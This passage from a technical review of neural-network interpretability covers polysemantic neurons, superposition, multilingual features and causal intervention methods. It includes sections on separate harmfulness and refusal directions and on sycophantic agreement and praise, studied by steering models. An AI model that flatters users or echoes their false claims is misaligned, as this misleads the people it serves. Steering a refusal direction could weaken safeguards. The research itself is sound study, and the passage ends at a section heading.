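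Counting poles is useful for describing what a network does, but it hides one kind of sharing. In the [1, −1] toy network, two unrelated features share a single neuron completely, one on each side of zero, but a count of poles would show two poles that each serve a single feature. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of neurons serve a single concept.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditors ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting the weak responses increases the number of concepts attributed to it, though those concepts are related. Some of its apparently unrelated responses turned out to occur where the next word was "boat". The automated tool missed this pattern because it looked only at earlier text.

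Shone and Dunlap avoid this problem by looking at what a neuron adds. Because each pole always adds the same vector, a pole that combined two unrelated meanings would tend to add both whenever it became active. They saw this in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron has two unrelated triggers but adds a single name. It does this through its negative pole, the only one at which the gate opens.

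They found a similar pattern for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is quite different from a model representing cars with neurons that also detect dogs, an unrelated concept.

### How circuits separate a neuron's meanings

In the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak activations matter. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

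Tigges and colleagues then traced the circuit around each strong activation, meaning the earlier components that caused it and the later ones that used it. Activations with similar circuits form a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, and the rest had a few. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Modes help explain how a model can use an ambiguous neuron without confusing its meanings. If different earlier neurons activate the Colorado neuron in its rare tornado mode, then those neurons already distinguish the state from the storm. A later layer can combine their signals with the ambiguous one, just as a later neuron could pick out a car from the pattern (1, 1). It does so in a given case only if the two modes also have different effects in later layers.

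Tigges and colleagues also had research agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge model using these descriptions distinguished text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, a description could omit a second, unrelated meaning. If half the test passages activate the neuron, and 5% of those do so through the omitted meaning, a judge could miss all of them and still be right 97.5% of the time.

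A more demanding test replaced a neuron's activations with activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron was strongly active, the simulated activations undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

Earlier work from outside Goodfire had already suggested the same thing. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to choose between "are" and "is" after "The parents". They set every neuron outside a selected group to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. Leaving about 200 neurons unchanged preserved nearly all of the preference, while setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

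### Sparse neurons can still have many meanings

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the result for one model holds more widely. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured the smallest share of neurons that each could keep per token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%.

The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000 because the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, looks less sparse when the count includes the one expert they left untouched, which processes every token. Their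 rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although 12% would be enough if all the neurons were ranked together.

These numbers matter to anyone who hopes to interpret a model neuron by neuron. They are less useful for explaining why concepts share neurons, since 286,000 active neurons could each have one clear meaning. Sparse activity is also compatible with packing. A neuron that stored 80 unrelated features, each present in one token out of 1,000, would be active on only about 7.7% of tokens. The toy model packed rare features together, so Goodfire's evidence about modes is more informative here than its evidence about sparsity.

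Another result from inneratom-ai does concern meaning. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens by similarity with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the text. A neuron might respond to two unrelated concepts, but the router keeps them apart if it sends the neuron only one. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

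### Packing in the residual stream

Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that both sides may be right about different parts of the network. On this view, a transformer using close to its full capacity packs extra features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in its neurons.

One reason is that the residual stream is much more crowded than the neuron layers. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 dimensions, while hundreds of thousands of neurons read from it and write to it. Another is that if the neurons were packed as well, interference would build up at every step, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worth the neurons it would take. Linsefors also cites results from a method called VPD, in which a language model's neuron layers had fewer active components than neurons.

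Experiments with toy models don't settle the matter. The 50-neuron network in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* turned out not to do packed computation, and a later version did any only with an unusual penalty on errors. Turner and colleagues still describe language models' neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features depending on context. They agree with Linsefors about the residual stream.

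When Arora and colleagues built circuits from the entries of the vector that a neuron layer adds to the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many units as when they used the neurons' activations. This is consistent with Linsefors's view, but it doesn't prove packing. Even in a space with plenty of room, features would be spread across many entries if their directions didn't line up with individual ones.

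If Linsefors is right, two concepts that activate the same neuron probably have something in common, but two directions with a cosine of 0.3 in the residual stream may be unrelated and overlap only to save space. Many studies of overlap, including most that compare difference-in-means directions, measure the residual stream.

### The choice of text

A neuron can seem to respond to only one concept because researchers haven't tested it on text that would reveal another. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the documents and prompts used to reach them, and that an explanation of a neuron should predict what happens in new situations. The post suggests testing with random strings of words, strange tokens known to disrupt models, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and puzzles whose rules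 the model has to learn from the prompt.

The objection is particularly relevant to conflation, which shows only in cases that separate the two concepts. These cases may be too rare in ordinary text to influence an average over billions of tokens. The rate of about 1% that Shone and Dunlap report also applies to the cases they sampled, and could be higher on text chosen to bring two concepts into conflict.

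### What the reason for sharing implies

Suppose one neuron responds to sports cars and violins, and another to sports cars and vans. If the network put violins with sports cars only because the neuron had spare capacity, the pairing is not evidence of how the model categorizes them. A copy trained from a different random start might have paired violins with ferns.

Retraining can therefore help to identify arbitrary sharing, because pairings that change from one copy of the network to the next are probably arbitrary. Pairings that recur need an explanation, but similarity may not be the reason. In the toy model, features that never occurred together tended to get opposing directions, so two concepts could repeatedly share a neuron because they rarely occur together. For a recurring pair, it is worth checking whether both concepts push the neuron's activation in the same direction, and whether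 the same later neurons use both.

If the neuron for sports cars and vans reflects generalization, the model has grouped the two because they are alike in some way that helped in training, and it may not represent any finer distinction between them. Cammarata's conclusion is encouraging for people who want to interpret networks, but it also makes a shared neuron a stronger reason to look for conflation. If the network packed concepts into neurons arbitrarily, a shared neuron would be almost no reason to suspect it.

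Even then, the coarse neuron alone doesn't show that the network can't distinguish a sports car from a van. Other neurons may respond to low roofs or sliding doors, and the combined pattern would separate the two. To find out, a researcher would show the network sports cars and vans in similar settings and train a probe to tell them apart from the activity of the whole layer, then repeat this for earlier and later layers. If only the earlier layers separate them, the network has discarded the difference by this layer.

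Cammarata's series of networks could help researchers choose these tests. A researcher who doesn't know which distinctions a small network has merged can look at a larger one trained on the same pictures. Where one coarse neuron in the small network corresponds to several fine ones in the large network, the researcher can use the fine neurons to help choose which pairs to compare.

### The same meaning in several languages

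A model can share many neurons between languages and still distinguish them. This sharing also makes it harder to count a neuron's jobs, because an auditor has to decide whether a neuron for the same idiom in two languages has one job or two.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a replacement for its neuron layers, made up of 30 million features that are mostly inactive at any time, and traced which features, rather than which neurons, led to the answer. They then tested this account by changing activations in the original model.

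The model used similar circuits for all three prompts. Features for "small" and for antonyms led to features for "large", while a separate group tracked the language of the prompt and selected the right output word. Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language.

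This resembles the toy code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. Meaning and language have their own features, and the model combines them. Lindsey and colleagues could change each part on its own:

| What they replaced | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| Antonym features with synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" features with "hot" features | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
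| Features for one language with those for another | An opposite of "small" in the new language |

The replacement features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is better evidence of a common code than overlap alone, because the later parts of each circuit could use them. However, the synonym swap required an unnaturally strong change, six times the features' normal activation.

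The antonym and synonym features also show how measuring overlap can mislead. They have opposite effects on the answer, yet every antonym feature's input direction had a positive dot product with every synonym feature's. This makes sense, because both kinds respond to a request for a related word. Someone who compared only the input directions could easily have concluded that the model hardly distinguishes antonyms from synonyms.

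To see how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one. If one version activated features A, B and C and the other activated B, C and D, the score would be 2/4. They compared these scores with those for unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers and few at the beginning and end, where the model processes particular words. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

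*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports the same arrangement in models trained for the study on different mixtures of languages. Representations were nearly identical across languages, but features specific to one language became dominant in later layers.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" connect more strongly to English words than to words in other languages. Producing the right word in those languages depends more on extra features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. A model could therefore switch to English because its language signal was too weak, even if it still distinguished English from French.

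A shared code for meaning doesn't show how well the model separates the languages. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tested this for four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models. For each of the 28 language pairs, they took words and their translations, subtracted the vectors that the model uses to score them as possible next tokens, and averaged the differences to get a direction from one language to the other.

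They compared these directions with an adjusted dot product, *u*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors for the whole vocabulary. The adjustment gives less weight to directions along which the vectors vary more. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) have an ordinary dot product of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the vocabulary has a variance of 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two axes are uncorrelated, the adjusted product is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The ordinary product was positive only because it gave full weight to the first axis, along which the vectors vary more.

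After the adjustment, most directions that had no language in common were close to perpendicular. That alone is weak evidence because, as Marinov and colleagues acknowledge, directions in a high-dimensional space are often nearly perpendicular. They put more weight on the exceptions, which followed known similarities between languages. For instance, Spanish and Portuguese texts were harder to separate than texts in less similar languages. Adding a language direction to the model's state made words in that language more likely, but gave little control over the text it then wrote.

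Arbitrary packing would not produce overlaps that follow the relationships between languages. But the overlaps may reflect similar spelling more than similar meaning. Spanish and Portuguese share many word forms, and directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Shared spelling is much less likely to explain the features that English and Chinese share in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

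## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the concepts separately

When Jain and colleagues deleted the directions for one mode of sycophancy, they measured only how far the model's next word changed. Testing whether a model uses two concepts separately requires a task for each. While the model runs, the researcher changes its representation of concept A and measures performance on both tasks, then does the same with concept B. If each change affects only its own concept's task, the concepts are separately modifiable.

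### Three ways to change a representation

If adding a vector for concept A to a model's activations changes its answers on A's task, later layers respond to that direction. The model may still not rely on it in normal use.

Ablation removes the component of an activation *a* along a unit vector *u* by replacing *a* with *a* − (*u*·*a*)*u*. If performance then drops on A's task but not on B's, the model needs that direction for A but not for B. If performance drops on neither task, the model may not use the direction, or it may have retrieved the same information from another token or compensated in later layers.

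An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies part of a model's state from its run on one input into its run on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save a component's activation on the Eiffel Tower prompt and substitute it for that component's activation on the Colosseum prompt. If the model then answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

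Researchers can also copy a single direction *v* of length one. If *s* is the activation on the source prompt and *h* the activation on the prompt that receives the copy, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*h*)*v*

This gives *h* the source's strength along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged.

Suppose one prompt describes a red square and another a blue circle. A researcher takes the part of the model's activations believed to represent colour and copies it from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first. The model should then answer "blue" when asked about the colour and still answer "square" when asked about the shape. If it answers "circle", the copied part also carries shape. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. The test is more demanding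 than steering because it requires a particular answer to each question.

| Changing A affects | Changing B affects | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A's task only | B's task only | The model uses the concepts separately on these inputs |
| Both tasks | B's task only | The model uses A to work out B |
| Both tasks | Both tasks | Conflation, a shared step, or vectors that each contain some of the other concept |
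| Neither task | Neither task | The interventions missed what the model uses, or it compensated |

### Why changing one concept can move the other

A cross-effect, in which changing B affects A's task, is hard to interpret. Suppose a later layer measures A with the linear readout *w*. Adding the vector *v* for B, at strength *α*, changes the reading from *w*·*h* to

*w*·(*h* + *αv*) = *w*·*h* + *α*(*w*·*v*)

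The cross-effect is therefore *α*(*w*·*v*), which depends on both the readout and the vector. In the table, the direction for A is always (1, 0) and *α* is 1.

| Vector for B | Cosine with A's direction | Readout for A | Change in A's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1, −0.75) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The first two rows come from the earlier example and have the same overlap between directions, but the readout (1, −0.75) cancels the interference. In the last row the directions don't overlap, but B still changes A's reading because the readout gives some weight to B's direction. If adding a vector for plausibility makes a model call more arguments logically valid, its readout for validity may simply depend on something that validity and plausibility have in common.

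An intervention that changes one concept's reading without changing the other's is much more informative than one that changes both. Suppose the readout for A is (1, 0) and the readout for B is (0.6, 0.8). Adding either concept's direction changes both readings, but adding the vector (0.8, −0.6) changes A's reading by 0.8 and B's by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Such a vector exists whenever the two readouts are not multiples of each other. If they are multiples, every vector changes both readings in the same proportion, and the model conflates the concepts as far as these readouts are concerned. A researcher who sees a cross-effect should therefore look for a vector that avoids it before concluding anything.

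The examples used to compute a vector can also cause a cross-effect. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in a dataset and 10% of harmless ones, the difference-in-means vector for harmfulness also contains 0.8 times the refusal vector.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models.

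The model's mistakes are cases where harmfulness and refusal differ, since it refuses some harmless requests and accepts some harmful ones. The team examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. Between the two are fixed formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At each position, the team formed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to.

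| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

The activations therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by the model's decision at the end of the prompt. A study that measured activations only at the end of the prompt would have missed this difference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters at the end of the prompt might still reflect harmfulness, if the model accepts harmful requests because it misjudges them as harmless.

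Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1, yet adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests. If we measured only refusal, the two directions would seem to have the same effect. We would expect this if judging a request harmful normally leads the model to refuse it.

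The team therefore designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. The prompt describes a user's request, asks whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is a typical refusal word, but here it means the request is harmless.

| Request | Normal answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
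| To make a cake | No | Certainly (vector added) | No |
| A harmful request | Certainly | No (vector subtracted) | No |

The table gives the typical answers. Adding the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No", even for harmful requests. If that direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have pushed the model towards "Certainly", so this is good evidence that the two directions represent different things.

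The result for harmless requests is weaker evidence for the team's interpretation that adding refusal leaves the model's judgement unchanged. Adding refusal also pushes the model towards the word "No", which could hide a small increase in judged harmfulness. For harmful requests, the same push produces an answer that contradicts the model's normal judgement. Using neutral answers, such as "blue" for harmful and "green" for harmless, would separate the judgement from the vocabulary of refusal.

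A reader of the team's online summary made a related objection, that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model produce words of refusal, and that the meaning of those words depends on the context. They added that without the two fixed answers, a steered model may decline to answer in some cases and say something like "No" in others.

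Harmfulness and refusal cannot be modified fully independently, because changing harmfulness also changes refusal. The dependence is mainly one-way, as it would be if the model used its representation of harmfulness to decide whether to refuse. This asymmetry is enough to reject the assumption that a single direction represents both. Zhao and colleagues also used the model's internal representation of harmfulness to build a safety classifier, whose accuracy was competitive with that of Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

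### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated two forms of sycophancy, which researchers have often treated as a single tendency. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whatever answer it gives to the question. The researchers compared both with genuine agreement, in which the model repeats a user's true claim. They used questions about arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only those the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer.

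In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 by layer 25. The similarity rose somewhat again from layer 30. The cosine similarity between praise and either form of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout.

The team then steered with each difference-in-means vector, one layer at a time, and counted how often each behaviour occurred. The table gives the average change across all layers, in percentage points.

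| Model | Vector | Change in the intended behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Many layers contribute little to these averages. In the three models tested, 11% to 63% of layers, depending on the behaviour, allowed a change of at least three points and at least three times the largest side effect.

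The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is convincing. Adding the praise vector to Qwen3-30B had almost no effect on how often it agreed with false claims. The unsteered model almost never agreed with them, so the vector should have raised false agreement noticeably if praise and false agreement came from one tendency to please the user.

The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separate is weaker. Before steering, the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The team therefore added the vector for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. But a single vector for agreeing with the user would give the same results. Adding it would increase agreement only with false claims, because the model already agreed with every true one. Subtracting it would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, because the model already agreed with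 almost no false ones.

The low cosine doesn't rule out a common agreement feature either. Suppose the model has one axis for whether it agrees and another for whether the claim is true, each with values of 1 and −1, and all four combinations are equally common. Sycophantic agreement is at (1, −1) and the other three combinations average (−1/3, 1/3), so its difference-in-means vector is (4/3, −4/3). The vector for genuine agreement is (4/3, 4/3). These vectors are at right angles, even though the model has only one feature for agreement. In early layers that don't yet represent whether the claim is true, the vectors would be parallel, as the team found.

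A harder set of questions, based on common misconceptions, gives better evidence because the unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its replies, so steering could raise or lower that rate. The vector for sycophantic agreement changed sycophantic agreement about 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and the vector for genuine agreement changed genuine agreement about 2.9 times as much as any other. A vector for agreement in general should have changed the two kinds of agreement more evenly. Overall, the model clearly distinguishes agreeing with a true claim from agreeing with a false one, and can probably control them separately to some extent.

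Earlier researchers had changed several sycophantic behaviours at once with one vector. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, so it can change several separate readouts. Changing two behaviours with one vector is therefore poor evidence that they share a mechanism.

### Activations outside their normal range

Steering can put a model in a state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this can mislead. A circuit has three neurons and assigns an input to class A if their total activation is above zero. The researchers add the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B.

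| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either class B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the classification of both class B inputs, as the researchers intended. It changes the second through neuron 1, which the circuit normally uses, but it changes the first only through neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input.

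Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods, including mean-difference vectors, moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it lies along directions that don't affect later layers, so distance from natural activations is a poor indicator of harm.

Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successful interventions that relied on a hidden pathway.

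Liu and Chen ran a better check on later layers. They restricted each neuron there to the range it had on natural inputs with the same output, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The check worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range, but was less reliable when only the combination of activations was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. About 30% did in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had deliberately kept the intervention away from the directions most likely to be genuine.

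### Dormant pathways

Copying part of a state can cause similar trouble, even when both states are natural. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output but is 0 on both prompts. Copying either entry alone does nothing. Now copy the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 from (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The strengths along *v* are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the result is

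(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second entry has changed from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The copied direction got its information from an entry that later layers ignore, but it affected the output through the second entry, which was dormant on both prompts.

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and found it in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying activations along it produces the desired answer. The direction they found seemed to represent the order of the names, but it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task.

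Makelov et al. (2023) proposed removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore and testing whether the effect survives. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that this test can reject a correct direction. Their example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three neurons have activations *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output gives them weights of 0, 2 and 1. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the correct direction. Copying the activation along this direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Copying only the remaining part raises the output only to 1.8.

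Wu and colleagues argue more generally that natural activations vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may include some of those directions. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the intervention produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time in the layers concerned. Their example shows that the proposed test is unreliable, but not that every successful intervention can be trusted. Later work found a version of the problem that bears directly on conflation.

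Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tried to connect the gender of a sentence's subject with the number of its verb, which are unrelated in English. They trained a linear map on Pythia-1B so that copying a "feature" from a sentence about a woman into one about a man would change the verb from "is" to "are". The intervention worked well on new sentences. The map had combined a direction that separates men from women with another that controls the verb. Someone who looked only at the intervention's success might conclude that the model conflates being female with being plural.

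Running the model normally exposes the mistake, because changing "man" to "woman" in the prompt does not make the model prefer "are". In another example, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to control whether Llama-3.1-8B carried a one when adding. Removing it reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it contributed little to ordinary sums. A claim that two concepts are linked should therefore fit the unmodified model's behaviour when only one of them changes, and ideally the results of an ablation.

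### Effects that grow with the training method

Copying a learned direction can change the model's answer more than copying the whole state that contains it. In one published experiment, copying one direction for sentiment had 109.8% of the effect of copying the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains that, for small changes, the effects of parts of the state at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state moves the model's preference by 10 units and copying one direction moves it by 15, copying the rest must move it by −5. The direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it represents the concept more purely.

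The excess arises mainly because the standard training method keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. If researchers compare an inflated intended effect with a cross-effect, the cross-effect looks small. They can avoid this by reporting both as fractions of the effect of copying the whole state on each task.

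### Maps that are too flexible

The methods so far copy a linear part of the state, but a network might store a concept in a non-linear form. Researchers can search for such a concept with a more flexible map. The map converts the activations into new variables, the researcher swaps one of these variables between inputs, and the inverse map converts the result back into activations. The aim is to show causal abstraction, meaning that the network responds to such swaps in the same way as a simpler algorithm.

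*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that this test is trivial without limits on the map. If the network solves the task, and every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to any output, some map will match the network perfectly to any reasonable algorithm for that task. A flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply an activation that produces this answer, so the map performs the computation credited to the network.

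This also happens in practice. The team used sentences about two people, much like those in the GPT-2 experiment, and an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. With non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only after the model had learned the task.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Testing the map on new inputs is therefore necessary, but the result for random models shows that this test may not be sufficient. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the older problem of how flexible a probe should be, which researchers never fully resolved.

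If the activations preserve enough of the original input, a flexible enough map could produce two independent variables even in a model that treats the concepts as one. As with probes, a useful control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map separates the concepts equally well there, its success in the trained network is no evidence that the model learned to use them separately.

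## A complete test on one pair: logical validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not any of them are true. Here, a statement is plausible if it is true in the real world. People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on judgements of logic a content effect, and *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported the same effect in language models.

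Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause of this conflation inside ten models. They measured how much the models' representations of validity and plausibility overlap, steered the models with both representations, and compared the results with the models' mistakes.

### Four kinds of argument

The models judged syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion relating three categories. The table gives an example of each combination of validity and plausibility, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on all test syllogisms of that kind when it answered without reasoning first.

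| Syllogism | Valid? | Plausible conclusion? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | Yes | Yes | 100.00% |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | Yes | No | 60.92% |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | No | Yes | 67.50% |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | No | No | 98.04% |

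Validity and plausibility differ in the second and third rows. If all canines were both cats and dogs, some dogs would have to be cats, so the second argument is valid despite its absurd conclusion. In the third, every statement is true, but the argument is invalid because the premises only rule out cats and leave open whether any dogs are canines.

There are 64 pairs of premise forms. Bertolazzi and colleagues combined each pair with ten sets of categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each combination, which gave 1,280 syllogisms. About 42% are valid. The team kept 30% of the syllogisms for testing. They used three Qwen2.5 models, four Qwen3 models and three Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In a separate task, the models judged 1,056 conclusions on their own as true or false.

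### Measuring the content effect

The team's measure, the content effect, compares accuracy when plausibility and validity agree with accuracy when they conflict. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference is 100 − 60.92 = 39.08 points on valid arguments and 98.04 − 67.50 = 30.54 points on invalid ones. These average 34.81 points, which gives a content effect of 0.348. A model that judged validity purely by plausibility would score 1, and one that ignored plausibility would score 0.

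A general preference for the answer "valid" doesn't count as a content effect. A model that called every argument valid would be right about all the valid ones and wrong about all the invalid ones, whatever their conclusions, so its content effect would be 0.

All ten models showed some content effect when they answered directly, from 0.063 in Qwen3-32B to 0.418 in Qwen2.5-7B. But a model can show a large effect and still distinguish the two concepts. Among arguments with implausible conclusions, Qwen2.5-32B called 61% of the valid ones valid, compared with 2% of the invalid ones. Averaged over both kinds of conclusion, an argument's validity changed the rate of "valid" answers by 63 points, while its plausibility changed it by 35. The model therefore conflates the concepts only in part, since its answers depend on both validity and plausibility.

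### Two similar directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for each concept at the last token before the answer. They grouped the examples by the model's own answers, not the correct ones, so the validity vector points from arguments the model labels invalid to arguments it labels valid. In late layers, adding or subtracting either concept's vector reversed nearly all the answers on that concept's task.

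In the layers where steering worked well, the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.48 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. The team also computed control directions for two other choices, whether a request was harmful or harmless and whether one term was broader or narrower than another. The second control used the same ten sets of categories. The cosines between the control directions and the validity direction were only −0.17 to 0.13, so shared vocabulary and the two-answer format can't explain the overlap.

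Each vector also changed judgements on the other task. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where the plausibility vector reversed more than 75% of validity judgements and the validity vector reversed more than 75% of plausibility judgements. As with other cross-effects, any component that the two vectors share could be the cause.

This result also adds less evidence beyond the cosine than it seems to. Suppose the two vectors are equally long, with a cosine of 0.6, and later layers measure validity along the validity direction. Adding the plausibility vector then moves an argument 60% of the way from the average "invalid" position to the average "valid" one, and a typical argument has to move only 50% of the way to cross the midpoint.

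### Similar overlap with much less conflation

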